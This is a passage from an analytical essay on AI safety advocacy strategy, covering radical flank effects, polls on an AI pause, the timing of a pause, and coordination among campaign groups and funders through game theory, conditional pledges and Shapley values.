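A trial that counted only endorsements of a pause would leave out the campaign's effect on other safety policies. A congressional office that hears from a pause campaigner on Monday may be more willing to discuss mandatory audits on Tuesday, or less willing. The donor should count that change too:

value of the next unit ≈ *V* × *f*(*e*) + the sum of *V*ᵢ × Δ*p*ᵢ over all other policies

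*V* × *f*(*e*) is the unit's direct value, as before. *V*ᵢ is the good that another policy would do, and Δ*p*ᵢ is the change in its chance of passing, which can be negative.

These side effects matter most to people who think a pause is far off. The confident advocate in the threshold example expected the next $100,000 to add 0.02 points to the chance of a pause. If an audit law would do a tenth as much good as a pause, a 0.2-point change in that law's chance of passing would matter as much to her. The less confident advocate expected to add 0.40 points, so the equivalent change for her is 4 points.

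### Contrast and political capital

People who expect a loud demand to help usually argue from contrast. Audits look modest next to a halt in frontier AI, so a company or legislator may accept them to avoid something worse. Pause campaigners point to animal advocacy, where the Humane League criticised the meat producer Tyson Foods on social media while the Good Food Institute celebrated Tyson's investment in a clean-meat start-up. If the argument is right, moderate groups should get more meetings, better offers and more public support when the pause campaign is loud. In one online experiment that modelled such bargaining, a cooperative activist got higher offers when a confrontational activist could do more harm.

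People who expect harm think the demand uses up political capital. One researcher who had declined to sign the 2023 open letter ranked an early pause low among his requests to policymakers, because he thought its political drawbacks were large relative to its benefits. He preferred alignment research and government supervision of AI companies. Others worry that officials will see the whole field as extreme. If they are right, moderate groups will probably get fewer meetings with officials, companies will be less willing to give safety researchers access to their models, and opponents will attack audit bills as a step towards a ban.

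Goodwill lost by a loud pause campaign can harm other safety policies only if their advocates share the campaign's reputation. If each group has its own goodwill, PauseAI can use up its own without hurting an audit lobbyist.

A loud demand may also pressure experts to endorse it. One participant in an online exchange agreed that a good enough pause would solve the problem, but objected to making scientists say so. He compared this to expecting every climate scientist to call for an end to capitalism. Another participant replied that a scientist can say both that a pause would solve the problem and that a different policy has a better chance in practice. The first participant doubted that the public would follow the distinction.

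### Radical tactics and radical demands

Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, says that a group can be radical in its demands, rhetoric or behavior, and that whether these count as radical depends on how legitimate outside audiences find them. PauseAI makes a large demand but holds peaceful marches, while most of the research is about groups that damage property or block roads.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effects of a group's demands and tactics separately. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants read about a moderate group, described the same way to everyone, and a second group whose demands and tactics varied. In the climate experiment, the second group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and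 buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment, and from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. Support for the movements' broader aims did not fall.

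Radical demands had almost no effect on support for the moderates. The group most like PauseAI had a radical demand and peaceful tactics. In the climate experiment, support for the moderates was 70.2 points among participants who read about such a group, compared with 68.4 when the other group's demand was also moderate. In the animal rights experiment, support was 5.12 with the radical demand and 4.90 with the moderate one. Both differences are in the direction of a small benefit, but either could easily be due to chance. The samples were large enough that a big effect in either direction would probably have been visible.

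In the animal rights experiment, at least, a radical demand reduced support for the group that made it but not for the moderates. Support for the group averaged 2.53 out of 7 when its demand was radical and 4.46 when its demand was moderate. That loss was about twice as large as the loss from radical tactics.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it easier to contrast the groups, because participants read about one straight after the other. People who hear about the groups weeks apart may not distinguish between them. Opponents may also try to convince the public that the two groups are the same, as the AI industry could do with PauseAI and groups that want audits.

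Other experiments on tactics disagree about the effect on moderates:

- *Extreme protest and the cause.* Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff found in six experiments that extreme protest made people identify less with causes such as animal rights, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.
- *A large French sample.* *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment with 8,001 people. Extreme protest lowered support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions did more damage. It did not raise support for a moderate group.
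- *Catering and fracking.* Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering (485 people). In an American dispute over fracking (455 people), support for the radicals fell instead.
- *Activists and their cause.* Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Disruptive protest could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for climate action.

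The French sample is almost three times as large as the two American samples combined, so we can't count on radical tactics to help moderates. A pause campaign that started blocking roads might reduce support for AI regulation in general. But we can learn little from these results about a peaceful campaign that makes a large demand.

### Just Stop Oil and the civil rights movement

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect on Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after the protests, according to Social Change Lab, the research group behind the survey. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to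 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

A United Nations climate conference took place during the same two weeks and could explain much of the overall increase in support for Friends of the Earth. If the published regression and averages use the same scales, the average rise in awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for only about a third of that increase. People who noticed the protests may also have been following climate news more closely. Social Change Lab replies that awareness should then also have been associated with support for climate policies, and it was not.

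That reply strengthens the case for a radical flank effect but makes the effect less useful to the donor, who wants laws to pass. The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies was slightly negative, though not statistically significant. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with sceptics becoming a little less supportive of these policies and sympathisers a little more.

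In a 1988 book, Haines tracked the outside income of seven American civil rights groups from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the National Urban League to the more radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, the two most radical groups' income fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had encouraged white donors to fund the moderates. He also argued that officials facing a crisis chose the moderates' long-standing demands, as in the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

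Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of Haines's income figures are estimates or missing. Haines also had no income data for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, though he relied on both as examples of radicals who made moderates more acceptable. The moderates' income might have grown anyway, since civil rights had become the main domestic issue. The radicals differed from the moderates in both demands and tactics, so even complete and accurate income data would not show whether the demands or the tactics influenced donors.

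### How extreme a pause sounds to voters

Contrast and branding both depend on people finding a pause extreme. Polls suggest that most Americans do not, although their answers depend heavily on which other options the pollster offers. The table draws on Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

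| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | Some experts have proposed "a temporary pause" on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, until stronger rules exist. Support or oppose? | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Support for an immediate pause on development until safety is proven (the institute's summary of the question) | Just under two-thirds support |
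| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe, or have no regulation of AI producers? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same poll | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures and security standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Same poll | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |

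In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63% of voters supported a ban, but only 21% chose nearly the same ban when they could choose safety standards instead. The pollsters interpret the higher figure mostly as a rejection of having no rules. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the poll offered data centres with safety rules as an alternative. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

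Since 82% of voters agreed that companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI, and 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% must have held both views. They seem to want what a pause is meant to achieve, but by milder means. The standards in the question had to stop AI from evading human control, so this position is consistent, though optimistic about what standards can do. Most people persuaded by a pause campaign would therefore probably accept a good audit law. That is encouraging for advocates of audits, but it also suggests that a pause might be bargained away in negotiations.

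The ban divides the parties more than the standards do. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans in the poll chose the ban, while 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards. If voters come to see AI safety as a campaign for a ban, the issue could become more partisan, as some early pause advocates feared. The gap over the ban is still small for American politics.

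There is also no sign of a broad backlash so far. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held this view in February. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported 64% in an October poll, with 27% calling the pace about right and 8% too slow. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the October poll chose one of the three answers. But public calls for a slowdown grew much louder between the two polls, and a large backlash would probably have shown up despite this difference.

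The reason a campaign gives for its demand may matter as much as the demand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also questions leading with extinction, citing a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. PauseAI therefore faces an awkward choice, because its reason for wanting a pause is also one of the least persuasive.

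A real incident can make that message easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which participants rated messages as they listened. In July, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei left liberals fairly convinced that AI could be catastrophic, but did not convince conservatives. In August the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and both sides found the danger much more plausible. They also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Conservatives accepted specific measures, such as a "kill switch", more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the US held back, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

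None of this directly tests whether hearing about a pause campaign changes support for audits. The donor could pay a pollster to test that by showing half of 8,000 people a short news story about PauseAI and the other half an unrelated story, then asking everyone whether they support mandatory audits. If about 65% support audits, a sample of that size would probably detect a three-point change. At $5 a response, the survey would cost $40,000. A similar test on congressional staff would be more relevant but harder to run, because there are far fewer of them and they rarely answer surveys.

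### Whether an early pause uses up a later one

The political capital argument also applies to timing. The researcher who did not sign the 2023 letter thought willingness to pause would do much more good later, and that a voluntary pause at that point might give up the chance of one when it mattered more. Others say society may get only one chance to pause. One of them thought a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI could help solve the problems the pause was meant to address, and that pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

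This argument is much weaker against a global pause. A company or country that stops alone uses up its lead, which it can do only once, but countries that stop together don't have this problem. The researcher said he might feel differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers, and a pause organiser reports that he later told her he had meant unilateral pauses.

Even if a late pause would do ten times as much good as an early one, the case for waiting also depends on how likely a late pause is and how much an early one would reduce that chance. Suppose an early pause does 1 unit of good, a late one does 10, and a late pause has a 20% chance of happening without an early one. If an early pause made a late one impossible, it would gain 1 unit and lose an expected 2. If it only lowered the chance of a late pause to 15%, it would gain 1 and lose an expected 0.5. If a late pause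 had less than a 10% chance to begin with, the early one would be the better choice even if society could have only one. The one-shot argument is therefore strongest for people who are fairly hopeful that a later pause will be politically possible.

Grace argued in summer 2026 that an early pause is at least as likely to help a later one as to hurt it. She says many people withhold support for a pause because they think it is impossible, and a first pause would show them that it isn't. It would also leave governments with the machinery for another, so they would not be attempting their first pause at the most dangerous moment. She thinks the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would become more active after seeing institutions change the course of a technology. She adds that nobody can stop AI development at a precise second, and that waiting until everyone is sure the models are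 dangerous means starting too late.

Dickens (2026), who agrees with her, gives reasons in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* to expect that waiting will make a pause harder. His main worry is that human-level AI will be so profitable that companies will fight hard to continue. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Secret projects will be much harder to catch if one person in a garage can do work that used to take a team of PhDs. He also doubts that a plan made today would still work after AI had transformed the economy. He notes, however, that AI may take people's jobs and make the public so hostile that a pause becomes easier. He hopes this will happen, but doesn't want to rely on it.

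One of Grace's readers doubted that practice always helps, since the politics of Covid measures may have left the world less prepared for another pandemic. Lockdowns became unpopular and gave opponents years to organise. Other readers replied that a pause in AI research would hardly disturb most people's daily lives, and that people also gained useful experience of making vaccines quickly during Covid. The first reader then said that a first attempt helps if people afterwards think it was fair and worthwhile, and was much less sure that the comparison applied to AI.

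That condition seems right, and it is a reason to prefer a pause with a visible purpose. A pause that produced no safety results would give opponents an easy argument against the next one. Another reader thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely, and worried most about a unilateral pause that let China catch up while the immediate risk was still low.

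Some readers thought governments could stop development much faster than Grace assumed. They cited the US government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model in June, and one guessed that simply telling the big American companies to stop would achieve 80% of a proper pause. Others replied that the restrictions had stopped the public from using a model but hadn't kept anyone from developing the next one. An international pause would also need negotiations, which one reader expected to fail the first time and then to produce an agreement that took effect two years later.

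The events of 2026 are some evidence against the strict one-shot view. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic later postponed a training run. Neither seems to have used up the willingness to slow down, since proposals for a slowdown became more common in the following months. But both pauses were short, cost the public nothing and came during a series of alarming incidents. A year-long halt that hurt the stock market could turn people against another halt.

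An organiser of marches on the AI companies told Grace's readers that protest had already changed what the companies say. After one march, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other companies verifiably did the same, and OpenAI wrote that coordination, including on slowing down, would become more important. The organiser believes the protest was instrumental in OpenAI's statement but said the reasons had to stay private, so nobody else can check the claim. Both companies also had other reasons to write what they did, including their own progress in automating AI research. If the claim is true, a loud demand for a pause helped win a milder promise, as the contrast argument predicts.

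An advocate who would prefer a later pause may have reason to campaign now. Dickens notes that by the time politicians agree to a pause and someone has written the rules, AI may already have reached human level. If winning and negotiating a pause takes two years, a campaign that starts in December 2026 could bring a pause at the end of 2028.

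## Whether a community should decide at the margin

A donor who decides at the margin treats everyone else's spending as fixed. But PauseAI, ControlAI, the large foundations and thousands of individual donors all choose at about the same time, and the best choice for each can depend on what the others do. A community can then get a poor result even though nobody in it has made a mistake.

### Ten groups and one policy

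Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten advocacy groups each have one unit of effort to spend. A policy that would do 100 units of good passes if at least six of the groups campaign for it. A unit of effort spent on anything else does 5 units of good.

| Groups that campaign | Value of the policy | Value of other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
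| 6 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A group that campaigns alone gives up 5 and gains nothing. A group gains by joining only when five others have already joined, because it then gives up 5 and adds 100. If each group expects the others to stay out, all ten will stay out, and their expectations will be correct. Together they will achieve 50 when they could have achieved 120. Their caution is understandable, because the worst result in the table occurs when a campaign is one group short.

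An outcome is a Nash equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. This example has two kinds of equilibrium, one where nobody campaigns and one where exactly six groups do. What each group should do depends on what it expects the others to do, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt between two countries.

Those expectations are easy to mistake for facts. Elmore (2025), in *EAs forgot what “marginal” means*, complains that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, often treat one possible future as inevitable and call decisions based on it "marginal". Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says a marginal decision should start from what other people are actually doing. In the example, "the other nine will stay out" is a forecast about groups that have not yet decided.

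She also objects to people who use "marginal" to mean the best thing anyone could do, or to describe long shots with enormous payoffs. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda replied that she seemed to disagree with other people's estimates rather than their use of the word. He is probably right about the long shots, since whether a small chance of a technical breakthrough is worth more than patient persuasion depends on those estimates. But her point about forecasts holds whatever the estimates are.

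### Dietz and Broi on acting together

Philosophers have argued about the same problem as part of a wider complaint that effective altruism neglects political and economic institutions. Brian Berkey replied that effective altruism already recommends working for a reform if your effort would help bring it about. If too few other people will support the reform, he argued, your effort would be futile and you should help someone else instead.

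Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, argues that a group can fail even when each member makes the best choice at the margin. He imagines two donors who can each give to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, or to a campaign against immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The campaign lifts millions if both donors support it and nobody if only one does. If both give to GiveDirectly, each has done the most good possible given the other's choice, but together they have failed the millions of people the campaign would have helped.

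Dietz concludes that groups have obligations of their own. On his view, effective altruism is right about what each person should do but leaves out what people should do together. Individual and group obligations never conflict, because if one member could improve the group's best result by acting differently, it would not have been the best result. So when six of the ten groups campaign, each is also doing the best it can individually. But each can do its individual best without the groups achieving the best result together, as happens when nobody campaigns.

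A group's obligation still has to change what some person does. Dietz suggests "team reasoning", in which each member asks what the group should do, then does their part if they expect the others to do theirs. He admits that a real case of the failure is hard to find. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, had donated about $25 million by the time he wrote. Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign outspent Donald Trump's by about $370 million and lost, so adding the members' money might not have changed the result. But Dietz expects effective altruists to keep avoiding politics, because they look for neglected causes and political campaigns attract a lot of attention.

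Broi doubts that team reasoning adds anything, because it gives me no reason to join if I don't expect you to cooperate, and if I do expect it, the consequences already give me a reason. He also points out that contacting other people has an expected value of its own. In the ten-group example, an agreement among six groups raises the total good by 70. A round of phone calls that lowers that total by 1 is therefore worth making if it has more than a 1 in 70 chance of producing the agreement.

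Broi has the better theoretical argument. Dietz may still be right about habits, because people who regularly ask what they could achieve together are more likely to think of making the calls. Neither argument helps much when the groups disagree about the policy itself. Leicht and PauseAI, for example, might still disagree about whether a pause is worth 100 after weeks of discussion.

Broi thinks a stronger criticism is that effective altruists often work on the assumptions that returns diminish and that one should take the easiest opportunities first. People who make these assumptions need to coordinate only to avoid putting too much money into the same project. They have no reason to add up what everyone could spend on one large project, so they may never notice that six groups together could pass the policy.

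Easy gains can also make a larger change harder to win. Broi cites the worry that when a charity provides a service in place of the state, the people most able to lobby the government use the charity and stop lobbying. Some animal advocates fear that welfare reforms weaken the case for ending animal farming. A 60-day waiting period for new AI models might likewise satisfy voters who would otherwise demand a pause. Broi argues only that effective altruists might overlook a good large project, not that one exists and is going unfunded.

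### When past results are a poor guide

Côté and Steuwer point out that judging a campaign by its past returns can be especially misleading when the first people to join lose out. Where men will marry only women who have undergone genital cutting, a family that abandons the practice alone harms its daughter's marriage prospects, and the gains come only when enough other families follow. Similarly, the first AI company to pause loses customers and researchers, even if it would gain from a pause that every company joined.

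A lack of early results is therefore weak evidence against a campaign, but a cautious donor may still prefer charities with well-measured results. Côté and Steuwer consider this preference reasonable but not obligatory. They add that if all donors are cautious in this way, they will keep funding health and income and neglecting liberty and justice, which are harder to measure. They conclude that effective altruists can reasonably give to either kind of charity.

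This helps less with the choice between a pause campaign and alignment research. Côté and Steuwer compared social change with bednets, which researchers have tested in randomised trials. No trial has shown how much a dollar of alignment research lowers the risk of extinction, so it is not a safe option in the way bednets are. A donor choosing between two very uncertain projects still has to use rough probabilities. Côté and Steuwer acknowledge that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some projects.

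Laboratory work also suggests that opinion polls and rewards for people who move first can speed up social change. In the ten-group example, a funder could promise each group that joins a replacement unit if the campaign falls short. A group would then lose nothing by joining. The funder would owe at most five units, and none if six groups joined.

### Expected value with many groups

A group that decides at the margin can avoid much of the trouble by admitting that it doesn't know what the others will do. Suppose it thinks each of the other nine has the same independent chance *p* of joining. Its own unit matters only if exactly five of the others join, and the chance of that is:

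126 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁴

Joining is better than working elsewhere when this chance is above 5%, which happens when *p* is between about 27% and 82%. The campaign will probably fail anyway below that range and succeed anyway above it. When *p* is 50%, joining is worth about 25, five times the alternative.

However, uncertainty does not guarantee a good result. If all ten groups decided by tossing a coin, their expected total would be about 63, better than 50 but far below 120. If each thought the others had only a 10% chance of joining, joining would be worth less than 0.1, and all ten would stay out, which would seem to confirm their pessimism.

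A group should also count its influence on others. If it moves first and five others follow, the total is 120. If nobody follows, the total is 45. Moving first beats staying out if the chance that five follow is above 1 in 15. The possibility of partial success makes moving first riskier, because four followers would leave the total at 25. If four followers are as likely as five, each outcome needs a chance of at least 1 in 11 to justify moving first. This is still expected-value reasoning, but the group now has to predict how others will respond as well as the effect of its own unit.

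### Funding in blocks

A funder who holds six units can avoid the coordination problem by paying for the whole campaign. She would gain 100 if six units were enough, or 30 from funding other work, so she should back the campaign if six units have more than a 30% chance of being enough.

Her weakness is that everything depends on one person's estimate. If the policy actually takes seven units, she loses all 30. Because AI safety philanthropy is concentrated, a mistake at one foundation could determine whether a campaign exists. She may also misjudge how other funders respond. If she pays for four units and counts on two groups that had planned to campaign, those groups may move to something else once they see her money.

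### Conditional pledges

People who cannot run a whole campaign alone can promise to join one if enough others do. In the ten-group example, each group could pledge to campaign if at least five others did the same. If fewer than six pledged, nobody would campaign, so nobody would lose anything. If more than six pledged, they could draw lots to choose which six campaign.

MIRI supports a pledge of this kind for a march in Washington. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to march for an international treaty banning superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people pledge. It warns that a small march can "send the wrong message". By May 2026 it had 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* criticized that total for being smaller than the number of people who work in AI safety.

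MIRI tells supporters that they "can be sure" their presence will count. The condition ensures that nobody travels to Washington for an embarrassingly small march, but one marcher among 100,000 changes very little. A pledge probably matters more at the start, when it makes the total look achievable. *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* reports that the designer of the sign-up page wanted to pass 1,000 pledges for this reason, and argues that such pledges require little of the people who make them.

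Readers disagreed about how many marchers to aim for. One wanted to start with 10,000 and build up, citing the 2011 Moscow protests, which grew from one rally to the next. The designer thought a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, because both would require recruiting strangers and calling in favours from famous people. Another reader would fly to Washington for the larger march but not the smaller one. Others supported the aim but did not endorse the claim that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. A pledge needs a trigger and a demand that enough people accept, so the organisers have to settle some of the details before anyone marches.

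Campaigners have tried the same approach with companies. SFist (2026) reported that the group Stop the AI Race planned rallies outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March. The group wanted every chief executive to commit to a pause if every other leading company did the same, but did not specify what the pause should accomplish. Requiring everyone to agree gives each company a veto. If seven companies each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all seven will agree only 48% of the time. If only five had to agree, that threshold would be met 97% of the time, but up to two companies could then continue while the others stopped.

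*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a pledge in which researchers would promise to leave capabilities work for some months if enough colleagues at every frontier company signed. A website would publish anonymised totals and keep names secret until enough people had signed. According to the proposal, there is no risk-free way to check a work email address. Researchers could lose their jobs, and many foreign staff in the US would then have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. Staff at Chinese companies might face worse. The proposal suggests that even an unsuccessful pledge would help by showing that the industry cannot regulate itself, but companies could just as easily cite the low total as proof that their staff are not worried.

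Groups can also learn how much support they have by winning something smaller first. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) describes how the American campaign for a nuclear freeze began in 1980 with ballot measures in three state Senate districts in Massachusetts. Later votes covered about a third of the country's electorate, and an estimated one million people rallied in New York in 1982. Each local vote could succeed without the others, and the next group of organisers could see from each one that they would not be alone. But the freeze itself still required agreement between the US and the Soviet Union, which the local victories did not bring about.

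AI campaigners have started to gather behind a similar demand. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Humans in Control, for a walkout on October 20, 2026. A public list of partners functions partly as a pledge, because each organisation can see who else has joined, but it doesn't show how much money or staff time any of them will contribute.

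### Portfolios

Many advocates recommend mixing approaches, as Herd and cousin_it do for alignment research and slowing AI. In the ten-group example, every group could put 60% of its effort into the campaign and 40% into other work. The campaign would get six units of effort, the policy would pass, and the total would be 120.

But a portfolio can also leave every project too small. If each group gave the campaign 30%, the policy would fail and the total would be 35. If eight groups gave 60% and two gave nothing, the total would be 26. The ten groups therefore have to agree on the overall mixture before each chooses its own. They could also reach the same 120 if six groups worked only on the campaign and four worked elsewhere, which would let each group specialise.

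### Sharing the credit

When several groups win a policy together, each may want to know how much of the good it did. A group's *counterfactual impact* is the value of the world with it minus the value of the world without it. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) points out that this measure can give strange results when several groups act together. If exactly six groups campaign, the policy would have failed if any one of them had stayed out, so each has an impact of 100. Those impacts add up to 600, although the policy is worth only 100. If all ten campaign, the policy would have passed even if any one of them had stayed out, so each has an impact of zero.

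The *Shapley value* divides the credit differently. A group's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total when it joins, taken over every possible order in which the groups could join. If all ten groups campaign, each joins sixth in a tenth of the orders and adds 100 only in those, so each has a Shapley value of 10. If only six campaign, each gets 16.7. As EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains, the shares always add up to the total, and groups that contribute equally get equal credit.

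Shapley shares are fairer than counterfactual ones, but they can mislead a group that is deciding what to do. When all ten groups campaign, each gets a share of 10, which looks better than the 5 it would produce elsewhere. Yet the total would rise from 100 to 120 if four of them worked elsewhere. Shapley shares also don't help a group decide whether to move first, because the group's share depends on who joins later.

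*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* gives an example that seems to favour sharing credit. Three teams each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%, but each team has a 12.5% chance of being the sole team to succeed, so their separate contributions add up to 37.5%. The Shapley value would give each team 29.2%, a third of the 87.5%.

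Now suppose each team costs 20% of what a vaccine is worth. By the Shapley value, all three look worth funding, for a net gain of 27.5%. But a funder who adds teams one at a time would stop at two, for a net gain of 35%, because the third adds only 12.5%, less than its cost. Using marginal value leads to the right decision here, provided that someone decides in sequence. If all three teams withdrew at once because each would add only 12.5% as the third team, there would be no vaccine.

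Côté and Steuwer point out that calculating the Shapley value also requires knowing what every possible combination of participants would achieve. Advocates rarely have this information. Suppose a large funder holds five units and five small groups hold one each. If the policy takes six units, the funder gets 83% of the credit and each small group gets 3.3%. If it takes all ten, each of the six participants gets 16.7%. Someone who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether the funder deserves most of the credit or a sixth of it.

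### Who can decide at the margin

A small donor can safely decide at the margin, without a theory of collective action, when a campaign already has enough money to operate. If she adds $1,000 to a $15 million election campaign, for example, her gift will not change what other donors do, and each dollar raises the chance of success by nearly the same amount.

The donor with $100,000 would barely affect a national election campaign, but PauseAI's survival could depend on what she and a few other donors give. A foundation that can decide whether a campaign exists has to compare the whole campaign with the other uses of the money.

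People whose advice others follow also count as large, even if they have little money. Elmore's example is the advice to keep quiet about AI safety while rising through government. This may have been sensible advice for one more person, but that does not mean everyone should have taken it. If an influential adviser tells all ten groups that the campaign is hopeless, the campaign will fail because of that advice.

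The methods also require different information:

| Method | What the decision-maker has to know | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding at the margin | How much one more unit changes the chance of success now | Small trials, such as adding organisers in some districts |
| Funding a block | The chance that the whole block is enough | Similar campaigns, if any exist |
| Conditional pledges | How many participants are enough, and how many will keep their word | Polls and turnout at earlier events |
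| Shapley values | What each combination of participants would achieve | Seldom available |
| A complete strategy | How the chance of success changes at every level of effort, and whether the policy would work once passed | Expert judgement, and tests of enforcement tools |

Deciding at the margin requires knowing only how much a little more effort would change the results, whereas choosing a complete strategy requires knowing the results at most levels of effort. The effect of a little more effort is easier to measure, at least for partial results such as endorsements, but it doesn't show what would happen at six times the effort. Nobody can observe the results of much more effort without paying for a large campaign.

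Wrongly staying out of a campaign can lose more than wrongly backing it, and the mistake is harder to see. In the ten-group example, a funder who wrongly backs the campaign with six units loses the 30 she could have achieved elsewhere, and everyone can see that the policy failed. If she wrongly stays out, the loss is 70, but nobody can see that the policy would have passed with her support.
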